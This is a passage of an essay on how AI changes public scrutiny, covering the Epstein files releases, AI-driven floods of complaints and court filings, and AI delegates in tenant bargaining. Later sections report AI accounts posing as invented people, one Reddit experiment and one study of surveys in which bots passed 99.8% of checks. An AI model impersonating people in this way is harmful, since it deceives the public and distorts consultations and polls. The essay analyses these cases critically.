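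That software is older than today's language models, which can also explain why a clause looks unfair. The legal scholar Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, who worked on CLAUDETTE, and several colleagues see such tools as a countervailing power, much as Galbraith saw unions. Companies already use AI to study and influence their customers, so consumer organisations should have it too. The comparison overstates the tools' power a little, because a union can stop a factory, while a consumer group that finds an unfair clause still has to persuade a company, regulator or court to remove it.

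Human-rights investigators have used image recognition in the same way. The Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria, worked with the VFRAME project to search its videos for a type of cluster bomb. Pictures of the real weapon were scarce, so VFRAME also trained its software on images of computer models and printed replicas. The software saves people from watching hours of horrifying film. But it can misidentify similar objects as the bomb, and investigators still have to establish where and when a video was filmed and who fired the weapon.

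### Files that stay closed

In all these cases, somebody had already obtained the documents. The hopeful argument assumed that scrutiny is mostly reading and reasoning, but the Epstein files show that it also depends on obtaining the documents. The Justice Department said it would release only about half of the six million pages it had collected, according to CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*. It described the rest as duplicates, unrelated to Epstein or legally privileged. *Inconvenient fact about the Epstein files* (Tucker, 2026) says that within a month of the main release, news organisations reported that some records were missing, and the department said it was looking into whether it had improperly withheld them.

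Justice Department lawyers did much of the selection before any outsider's software could help. The department had given them a nine-page guide to sorting the documents. Once they marked a document "non-responsive", meaning unrelated to a list of nine topics, they could move on. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, argues that such labels let the department avoid the limits Congress had put on what it could black out. Without seeing the documents the lawyers set aside, it is hard to tell whether they misused the labels.

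Opening more of the files took a lawsuit. The journalist and lawyer Katie Phang sued in April over blacked-out passages. In June Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the government to lift several of the redactions or explain why it couldn't, and to release a list of everything it had blacked out. In July he made it hand over ten disputed records so he could compare them with the public versions. The Justice Department admitted it had blacked out Epstein's own email address by mistake, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's DOJ Forced to Hand Over Secret Unredacted Epstein Files*.

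Sullivan was still issuing orders in November, when he told the department to publish handwritten FBI notes by the 23rd unless it appealed, and to report on its review of foreign-language documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Gives DOJ 14 Days to Release FBI Notes*. The law had required publication within 30 days of November 2025. Although AI can search the three million released pages in minutes, Phang still needed a judge a year later to obtain a few notes.

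### More paper, or less

Officials who can't refuse to release records may try to make them hard to use. The Epstein files arrived out of order and without context, in folders with names like "Data Set 6", as the Columbia Journalism Review complained. Kessler thought the department was trying to overwhelm people with paper, and that AI would defeat this tactic. He was largely right about the paper, because once the Times and others had copied and indexed the files, the disorder no longer stopped anyone from searching them. A government should now assume that somebody will be able to find anything it releases.

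Disorganised files still take extra work at the start. Al Jazeera reported that Times staff had to page through more than 25,000 web pages by hand, some with broken links, while files appeared and vanished. A large newsroom has the staff to do that, and smaller ones can use tools that others have built. The Miami Herald, whose reporter Julie K. Brown had revived the Epstein story in 2018, searched the files with Pinpoint and Everlaw, a commercial legal tool.

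The department used Everlaw too, according to *DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software* (Legal AF, 2026), a commentary by critics of the administration. It had needed hundreds of lawyers to vet the files. As AI takes over more of this work, deciding what to withhold will get cheaper as well. That could speed up honest releases, but it could also let a dishonest agency find every embarrassing page before anyone outside sees it.

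Writing less is probably the more effective defence. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, with some messages set to delete themselves. The public learned of it because one of them had accidentally added a journalist. Reading more documents would not have uncovered a conversation that left no record, and officials who expect a machine to read all their emails have more reason to talk this way.

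Officials can't keep everything out of writing. A ministry has to record whom it pays and what it has ordered its staff to do, or it stops working. Old archives are also full of letters and emails written by people who assumed nobody would have time to read them. Watchers may learn more from those than from anything officials write now.

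## The cost of filing complaints, requests and lawsuits

Once a wrong decision has been spotted, somebody still has to appeal, complain to an ombudsman, ask for the missing records or sue to get it reversed. Oversight by complaint works only if people can manage the effort. AI has made complaining much easier, and the offices that have to answer are struggling to keep up.

### What keeps people from complaining

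In 2015 the public administration scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divided "administrative burden", the effort of dealing with the state, into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a right exists and how to use it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress and humiliation of explaining one's troubles to several officials. If an office wrongly cuts a woman's housing benefit, she may not know she can appeal, may not manage to write the appeal, or may be unable to face another refusal.

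The burden of filing limits how many people complain, request information or sue. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) write in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that many offices have only enough staff for the demand they are used to, and that some governments tolerate the burden or even keep it high on purpose. Who gets through has little to do with who is right, because a sick person with a strong case may give up while a persistent person with a baseless one keeps going.

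AI lowers the cost of filing complaints, requests and lawsuits. A chatbot can explain an official letter, check whether an appeal is possible and write the appeal. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI helps vulnerable people put their complaints into words.

### Looking for floods in twelve countries

Schmitz and colleagues call it "agentic flooding" when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public body that substantially strains the body. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web.

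To find cases, a language model listed 2,288 services in 12 countries that AI might affect. Further AI searches gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a person made the final decisions on which cases to include. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service cheaper to use, evidence of a corresponding change in demand, and a statement from officials or a reputable outside source that blamed AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The AI use for the whole search cost about $200.

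In 87 per cent of the cases, AI wrote text and people did everything else by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Some letters to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people acted in good faith, but some Brazilians claimed disability benefit with fake medical certificates written by AI. A few organised campaigns sent large numbers of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations.

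The method can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. It searched only for positive cases. Just 25 of them had figures over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The method probably also missed many real cases, because officials have nothing to notice when an AI agent fills in a short online form.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI didn't cause the rise in complaints, many officials and outside observers must have made the same mistake independently. But the mistake need not be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own delays. *Complaints of poor public services soar* (Mason, 2024) reports that British complaints about public services had already grown from 309,758 in 2015–16 to 425,624 in 2023–24, and chatbots can't explain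 most of that increase. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. The figures showed a broad rise, but none of the bodies seem to have formally analysed AI's part in it.

Schmitz and colleagues also built a risk matrix of 13 factors, some affecting how likely a flood of filings is and others how much harm it would do. A flood is more likely where good AI is widely available, the service accepts free text online, applying used to take a lot of effort, and a successful application brings a large benefit. It does more harm where the office can't process cases automatically, the law requires an answer to each one, and the budget is based on many entitled people never applying. Courts and tax offices look especially vulnerable. The factors come mostly from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well they predict new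 ones.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

American federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, so their figures on self-representation are better than most. The share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed near 11 per cent for about two decades, then reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed. Most of the growth was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts clearly. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

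The cases took no longer to finish, but they created more work for courts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that the court has to handle.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings started rising in 2021 and that household debt grew over the same years. People who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The debt explanation fits the data poorly, because nearly all the growth came from people who brought cases, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The response's stronger point is that federal agencies dropped many cases they had brought on behalf of consumers in 2025, leaving people to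 sue for themselves.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in these cases than in the petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners have little access to chatbots, so the gap supports the AI explanation. But prisoners also don't have car loans or new disputes with their banks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the economy.

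The text of the complaints is also consistent with other causes for the increase in filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 55 per cent more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, so about a third of their later cases were in excess of the earlier rate. But in the two categories that grew most sharply, the share of freely written complaints that read like AI text rose by only about 14 percentage points. This measure misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

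### Justified claims or noise?

These figures could mean that people who always had good claims can finally bring them. They could also mean that anyone can now fill a channel with filings, so officials no longer learn anything from them and have a reason to close the channel.

A falling success rate would seem to favour the second reading, but a model by Zhang and colleagues shows why it might not. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up. Let v be the value of the claim, p the lawyer's fee and d the cost of drafting the papers oneself. The chance of winning is L with a lawyer and S without one. Going alone is the best choice when

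d / S ≤ v ≤ (p − d) / (L − S).

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while people who represent themselves win 20 per cent of the time and spend effort worth $4,000 on drafting. Nobody then represents themselves, and people give up any claim worth less than about $16,700. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $400, people represent themselves in claims worth between $2,000 and $24,000. They would otherwise have abandoned most of these claims and hired a lawyer for the rest. The share of claimants who win in court falls because more of them have only a 20 per cent chance, but everyone who now represents themselves expects to be better off than before.

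Cohen-Sasson's findings are mixed. First-time filers brought 79 per cent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 70 per cent of the others, so serial litigants don't explain the apparent use of AI. The complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the others, and they won no more often. AI may not have caused the higher dismissal rate, because people may use it for claims that lawyers have already declined.

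Filings grew less among the poorest plaintiffs than among others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the $405 filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Given the overall growth in filings, this means cases with a waiver rose by about 31 per cent and cases without one by about 72 per cent.

Germany's social courts, which decide disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance, are a better place to look for people whom costs had kept from suing. Claimants there pay no court fees and need no lawyer, and judges must investigate the facts themselves. But lawyers are hard to find. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, said in taz's *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen* that one claimant had asked 25 lawyers and none would take the case.

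A survey reported by Bindra in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* found that ordinary cases in these courts rose by 10 per cent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 per cent. According to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*, urgent applications in Hesse rose by a further 76 per cent in 2026, and the state's justice minister called the success rate of the AI-written ones "extremely low". Besides AI, Hesse's social courts pointed to the cost of living and welfare reforms as causes (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

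In Saxony, claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 24.4 per cent of the urgent cases that judges decided in 2025, against 26.1 per cent the year before, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. These figures don't show a collapse in the quality of applications, but they cover applications of every kind and predate the latest surge. Fuchsloch said that some people who use AI get more money or avoid a cut, though clearly not most.

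The first reading is at least partly right about courts, because judges decide benefit cases on the facts. A tedious machine-written letter takes longer to read but doesn't change those facts.

The second reading fits channels in which the effort of writing showed how strongly people felt. An MP who received 500 letters about a hospital used to know that 500 people cared enough to write. Now half the emails to one Labour MP's office involve AI, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report from November. Another MP's office has stopped answering automated campaign emails to deal with individual constituents. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed responses to public consultations in batches. Someone who writes a careful letter may now get no more attention than someone who sends an automated one.

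Courts can shut people out too, though usually one at a time. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a man living in his car who used ChatGPT and Claude to file a new complaint with 50 additional documents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed his case for the second time and ordered the court to shred anything else he sent.

### How a backlog grows

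An office that can decide 1,000 cases a month keeps up if it receives 950. If filings rise by 20 per cent, to 1,140, it falls behind by 140 cases a month, or 1,680 in a year. A new case then waits about seven weeks before anyone starts on it.

Longer cases make this worse. If each one also takes 20 per cent more time, the office decides only 833 a month.

| Situation | Cases received | Cases decided | Added to the backlog each month |
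|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more cases | 1,140 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Each case also takes 20% longer | 1,140 | 833 | 307 |
| A fee then cuts demand to 950 | 950 | 833 | 117 |
| A length limit restores the old reading time instead | 1,140 | 1,000 | 140 |
| The office hires 37% more staff instead | 1,140 | 1,140 | 0 |

A fee that brings demand back to 950 still leaves this office falling behind, because it doesn't make each filing shorter. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of British council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now about ten times as long.

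Some real offices have coped better than the invented one. The social court in Detmold received 11 per cent more cases in 2025 and still reduced its backlog slightly, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. In Duisburg, where the court largely blames AI for a jump in urgent cases, the backlog grew by only 4.4 per cent, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). These courts may have had spare capacity because new social court cases in Germany had been falling since 2010, but that capacity may now have run out. Jens Blüggel, who heads the higher social court of North Rhine-Westphalia, said that the state's social courts receive 1,600 urgent applications a month and can no longer protect everyone's rights, according to HeadTopics' *Klageschwemme mit KI*.

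Courts hear urgent cases first, so a surge in filings makes claimants with ordinary cases wait longer. The delay often doesn't hurt the agency they are suing, because its decision may stay in force until the court rules. More complaints against officials can therefore leave those officials less accountable.

### Who drops out

The heads of Germany's higher social courts want to charge €15 for each urgent application, so that people consider whether they need one. Saxony and Hesse backed the idea in November, but the states' justice ministers could not agree on it. A working group is to make proposals by February.

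In the invented office, the fee has to make 190 people a month drop out. If one case in five is justified and the fee deters strong and weak cases equally, 38 of those people would have won. A fee could also deter strong cases more often than weak ones, because going ahead would depend on being able to spare €15. VdK, a German welfare association, says in Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026) that access to justice must not depend on what people can pay. Refunding the fee to winners would help, but they would still need the money in advance.

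VdK would rather limit claims to a few pages, as two European courts do. A page limit costs poor claimants nothing, and AI can shorten a text as easily as it can pad one. But people who don't know which facts matter may leave them out. A form with specific questions reduces that risk, especially if someone helps them fill it in. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), an association of German judges, proposes this kind of assisted digital access to the social courts. Saxony's justice minister opposes page limits but wants rules on how claimants structure their filings, according to *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*.

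Identity checks stop one person from sending hundreds of requests under different names, but they don't stop 190 people from sending one each. They also shut out people without identity documents, and may deter a civil servant who wants to complain about her own ministry.

Hiring more staff is best for the weakest complainants, because nobody has to drop out. But British councils get no extra money when complaints rise, and only Congress can create more US federal judgeships. The politicians who would have to fund the hiring are sometimes the subject of the complaints.

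AI could take over some of the reading. In 2027, Baden-Württemberg will start testing a system that organises and summarises filings for social court judges, who must still make the decisions. If summaries brought the reading time back down, the invented office would again decide 1,000 cases a month without turning anyone away. Software that ranks complaints is riskier. It could move a family facing eviction to the front of the queue, but also push a badly written letter containing a serious allegation to the back. An agency that sorts complaints about itself has little reason to look for such mistakes. An outside auditor could check for them by reading a random sample of the lowest-ranked complaints.

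Governments had responded in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods, but did not measure whether any had worked. They warn that governments will add obstacles first, because these are quick to set up, while designing a better service can take years.

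A short form with human help is much better than a fee for the weakest complainant. It also deals with overlong filings, which are the more common problem in the cases found.

### Requests for information

Reporters and campaigners also depend on the legal right to ask public bodies for their records. Transport for London received a record 4,769 such requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5 per cent above its previous peak. Britain's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued guidance in May 2026 because public bodies had reported long, repetitive requests that sometimes misquoted the law.

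Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a request written by AI is as valid as any other, even if it cites cases that don't exist. Officials should correct the mistakes politely, ask what the person wants and help narrow a request that would cost too much to answer. People monitoring government can also request a new kind of record, the prompts that officials type into AI tools for work.

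The guidance reasonably lets public bodies consider refusing requests that aim only to disrupt their work. But it also lets them consider refusing when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. Tenants in forty blocks who each ask for their own building's fire-safety report could look like such a campaign. How the guidance affects them depends largely on whether officials treat them as a nuisance or as separate people who share a landlord.

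Publishing the answers would remove some of the duplicate requests without refusing anyone. If the landlord's forty reports were online, the forty-first tenant would not need to ask. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that puts requests and replies online. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that publishing them can make asking easier while reducing the total work.

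Australia's government considered charging for information requests again, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Its opponents called the plan undemocratic. The wave may be real, but governments also have their own reasons to want fewer requests, and a fee deters embarrassing requests as well as pointless ones. It may also discourage a resident from asking why the council sold a playground, even if a large newspaper could afford to pay.

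## The cost of organising many people

A tenant can use a chatbot to write a good complaint about her landlord on her own, but she may need thousands of neighbours to make him act on it. Getting thousands of people to act together has always taken a lot of money and effort. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act together even when every member would gain.

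Suppose a landlord with 5,000 flats adds an unjustified charge of £10 a month. Each tenant loses £120 a year, and the landlord gains £600,000. A campaign that would get the charge dropped costs £30,000, or £6 per tenant. But a tenant who contributes nothing also saves £120 if the campaign succeeds. If each pound adds equally to the chance of success, one tenant's £6 raises it by 0.02 percentage points. That increase is worth £120 to the tenants as a group but only 2.4 pence to the tenant who contributed. The landlord keeps the full £600,000 if he wins, so he would be willing to pay lawyers £100,000.

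Olson thought large groups organised only if they could compel people to pay, as unions did with compulsory dues, or offer something that only members got, such as insurance. Tenants who are willing to pay, for example, still have to find one another and agree on what to demand. AI may make both much easier, but it does less to reduce the temptation to let others pay.

### Delegates that bargain for people

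The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining cost nothing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI to bring us much closer to costless bargaining. Everyone would have a delegate, an AI agent that learns what its owner wants and negotiates for them. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting the pollution.

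Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already sharply cutting the costs of finding partners and of negotiating and enforcing agreements. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that would identify possible coalitions and find deals using information that each side keeps confidential. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply, but leave open whether people will be better off overall. Cheap agents can also overload a market, as when employers receive more tailored job applications than they can read.

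### The tenants' case, step by step

Each delegate first interviews its tenant to learn the highest charge she would accept and how much risk she would take to avoid paying more. Suppose 1,000 tenants would rather pay the full £10 than fight, 2,000 would accept at most £5, and 2,000 at most £2.

Next, the delegates look for a common demand. Krier suggests that members of such a group enter their limits privately and let software combine them into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. 2,000 tenants support a cap of £2, but 4,000 support a cap of £5, because those who want £2 would still rather pay £5 than £10, so the software proposes £5.

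Then the tenants have to commit. They plan to withhold the charge until the landlord gives in, but anyone who does this alone may face eviction, so each promises to take part only if enough others do. Suppose 500 will withhold the charge if at least 1,000 tenants do, another 1,500 if at least 2,000 do, and another 2,000 if at least 3,500 do. Without coordination, even the first 500 wait for others to act. Software with access to every promise can work out that if all 4,000 act together, everyone's condition is met.

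Pledge websites could do that last step without AI. AI adds the interviewing, the reminders and the answers to thousands of questions from people worried about their leases.

The tenants also have to keep their promises. If the landlord quietly gives discounts to the 500 boldest tenants and one other, 3,499 strikers are left. The 2,000 who wanted at least 3,500 strikers then drop out, followed by the 1,499 who wanted at least 2,000, and the strike is over. The tenants could make their promises binding by contract, but Krier accepts that enforcing it requires courts.

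Krier is too optimistic, though, in arguing that people would report their true limits because exaggerating might kill the deal. A small exaggeration may win a better price at little risk. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller both keep their limits private, no voluntary procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal without outside money, and faster delegates don't change that result.

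### When everyone would rather somebody else paid

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, respond to the hope that free bargaining would solve Olson's collective action problem. They point out that people first decide whether to take part in the bargaining.

By their reasoning, the £30,000 campaign is worth running once 251 tenants join, because together they save £30,120. If exactly 251 join, each pays £119.52 to save £120, a gain of 48 pence, and none can leave without ending the campaign. The other 4,749 tenants save £120 each and pay nothing. If joining also takes £1 worth of effort, each of the 251 would be worse off, so nobody joins.

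People are a little less selfish than this. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment in which groups did better than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly when they were larger, but still fell short of the best outcome. Delegates might do worse than people, because a delegate that cares only about its owner's bank balance should advise her to stay out and let the neighbours pay.

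In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that groups can avoid this kind of free riding if individuals don't own all their actions. For example, a rule could let a majority vote bind everyone in the building. Someone with authority has to make such a rule, and software can't acquire that authority on its own.

AI probably helps more by lowering the cost of the campaign. If it cost £3,000 instead of £30,000, 26 tenants would be enough. If it cost less than £120, a single tenant would gain by paying for all of it, even if the others contributed nothing. This could happen with work such as checking the landlord's accounts or drafting a legal challenge, but not with a rent strike, which hurts the landlord only if many people join.

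### What the Habermas Machine tested

The best-known evidence that AI can help people find a common position is a Google DeepMind study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used a language model from 2022.

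Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the most successful drafts. The participants ranked those themselves, criticised the winner and ranked revised versions.

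In 75 groups, a participant also acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group liked best. The other participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. These mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced negotiator.

People also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of a group for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The machine's statements gave minority views at least proportionate weight. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups that disagreed, and their views got 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In a representative sample of 200 people, support for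 reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

Tessler and colleagues did not test groups larger than five, and the machine could not check facts. Participants also did not have to pay for what the group agreed, keep a promise or face an opponent, so agreeing that Britain should have fewer prisoners is much easier than withholding rent.

Some critics also doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. The tenants need a common demand, but a system built to maximise agreement could drop the complaint of the forty families whose flats are damp.

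Participants still had to do their own writing and voting. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do both on people's behalf. On their public website, agents interview their owners, remember the answers and join discussions while the owners are away. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

The delegates tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its owner about the topic, though Low and colleagues had only 33 such opinions to compare. They suspect that the model's views were replacing the owners'. Owners could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion.

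The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9 but represented the agents less well. Vagueness matters because a landlord can ignore a statement that charges should be fair in a way he can't ignore a demand for £5.

### Delegates of unequal strength

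Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that personal AI delegates would keep people from losing influence, even if the delegates were perfectly loyal. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states will have AI too. Today, someone who sues a giant company faces a better legal team, but its lawyers are human and she may outsmart them. If both sides relied on AI, her cheap model would probably lose to one with far more computing power.

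Kulveit also thinks organisations gain more from AI than individuals do. A big company loses information between departments and makes decisions slowly, and AI systems that share everything would remove much of that waste. But the tenants' delegates serve 5,000 people who want different things, so they still have to bargain with one another. Kulveit thinks that delegates help somewhat but that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

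Krier argues that agents will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poor people vouchers for them. The phone comparison is weak because, as Shahidi and colleagues note, an agent's price may rise with the stakes if it performs better with more computing power, although they expect the gains to level off. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich because they would have better agents.

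Who supplies the agent may matter even more. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers and may design to serve its own interests. If the landlord's app came with a free assistant, for example, tenants would be unwise to tell it the highest charge they would accept, because it might help the landlord charge that much.

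One commenter on Kulveit's post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and have all the delegates debate in a giant parliament. That would deal with inequality between citizens, but it would put the government in charge of the delegates who negotiate for them.

I think Kulveit is right about negotiations that depend on skill, but less right where the weaker side can withhold something. If 4,000 tenants each stop paying £10 a month, the landlord loses £40,000 a month however clever his agent is. But people will have less to withhold if employers stop needing their labour.

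People may still be able to withhold their data from AI companies, but a newspaper that refuses alone achieves little if the company can get similar reporting from other newspapers. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. Trusted organisations would negotiate for them, and could ask for payment and for limits on how the companies use the data.

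The proposal also faces Olson's problem, since each publisher would prefer to sell while the others hold out. Competition law may also forbid rivals from negotiating together, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand what is allowed. The AI companies already have copies of most old work, so bargaining power now comes mainly from new information. A newsroom that breaks stories every day has more bargaining power than a novelist whose books AI models have already been trained on.

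### Crowds that gather quickly

Social media made it easy to gather a crowd well before AI delegates existed. In January 2011, Egyptians used Facebook to call people to protests against President Hosni Mubarak, who resigned after 18 days. But the young activists who had called the protests did not take power. The Muslim Brotherhood, founded in 1928 and far better organised, won the elections that followed, and in 2013 the army overthrew its president.

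The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explained this pattern in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food and loudspeakers for about a quarter of a million people. The work was tedious, but it taught them to make decisions together and settle quarrels. A movement that gathers online can skip this work, but then struggles to change tactics or negotiate. The protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park had no accepted way to choose who would speak for them when the Turkish government offered talks in 2013.

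Tunisia had social media too, but it also had a national trade union with branches across the country. The union organised strikes in the 2011 uprising, and in 2013 it helped broker the talks that led to a new constitution. The comparison fits Tufekci's account but can't prove it, because Tunisia's army was much weaker than Egypt's. The union did not secure democracy permanently, and President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

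The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65 per cent of nonviolent revolutions worldwide succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did between 2010 and 2020. The ease of organising online is only one possible reason for the decline, because governments also got better at repression in those years.

AI delegates could fix part of what went wrong in Gezi Park. If the landlord offers a £6 cap, the delegates can put it to all 4,000 tenants and have an answer within an hour, which a Facebook page can't do. But tenants also need to trust one another when the eviction letters arrive, and people usually learn whom to trust by working together. If delegates do all the work, tenants lose that chance. The owners on Habermolt, who hardly ever corrected their agents, don't look like a group that would stick together under threat.

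### Fake neighbours

Cheap delegates also make it easy to invent members. If 600 of the tenants' 4,000 pledges come from accounts the landlord controls, only 3,400 people withhold the charge, and many of them had pledged on the condition that at least 3,500 would take part. Fake accounts can also make an unpopular policy look popular, or give officials an excuse to dismiss real protesters as bots.

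Companies were buying fake supporters before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. Many of the fake comments were easier to spot because they repeated the same text, which a language model can avoid by writing each one differently.

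Newer fakes are cheaper and more convincing. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that posed as invented people and filled in online surveys for about five cents each. It passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch bots. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to change the leading candidate in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls were close, and pollsters who recruit people by post are harder to fool.

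Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts had invented histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the study, the comments changed minds several times as often as comments written by people, and no user suggested that an AI had written them. After an outcry in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

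Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that swarms of AI accounts could maintain identities for months, adapt to replies and create the impression of a public consensus. They did not measure the effect of such swarms on politics. The Zurich experiment is evidence that single accounts can persuade people, but not that swarms can hold a false movement together.

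Shahidi and colleagues explain that requiring people to log in doesn't solve this, because a person can hand their account to an agent or open another after a ban. They discuss "proof of personhood", a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human. For instance, the company behind World scans people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice.

An iris scan carries a serious privacy risk, since nobody can change their eyes after a leak. Paying for scans can also tempt poor people to sell their data. In Kenya, many people let a project scan their eyes in return for cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the country's High Court ruled that the project had collected the data unlawfully and ordered the project to delete it.

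Cryptography can reduce the danger by letting people prove they are on the register without revealing which entry is theirs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, still sees a risk if each person gets only one identity. People would lose the protection of separate accounts under separate names, and a government could force someone to hand over the secret that links everything they have done. That would be especially dangerous for organisers, whom AI already makes easier to trace. Proof of personhood also can't stop a real person from renting out their identity.

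The tenants could post one code to each flat, for about £5,000 at £1 a letter, instead of relying on a register of all humanity. They could shuffle the letters first so that nobody knows which flat got which code. The landlord could then fake only as many tenants as he has empty flats. But once the real tenants withhold the charge, the codes no longer hide them, because he can find their names in his own accounts.

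## Whether exposure leads to consequences

Auditors and reporters usually depend on someone else to act on what they find, unlike tenants, who can punish a landlord themselves by withholding a charge. The hopeful argument's last premise, that more scrutiny leads to more restraint, assumes that someone will act. Researchers have tested this premise on local officials in several countries, mostly before AI could do any of the scrutiny.

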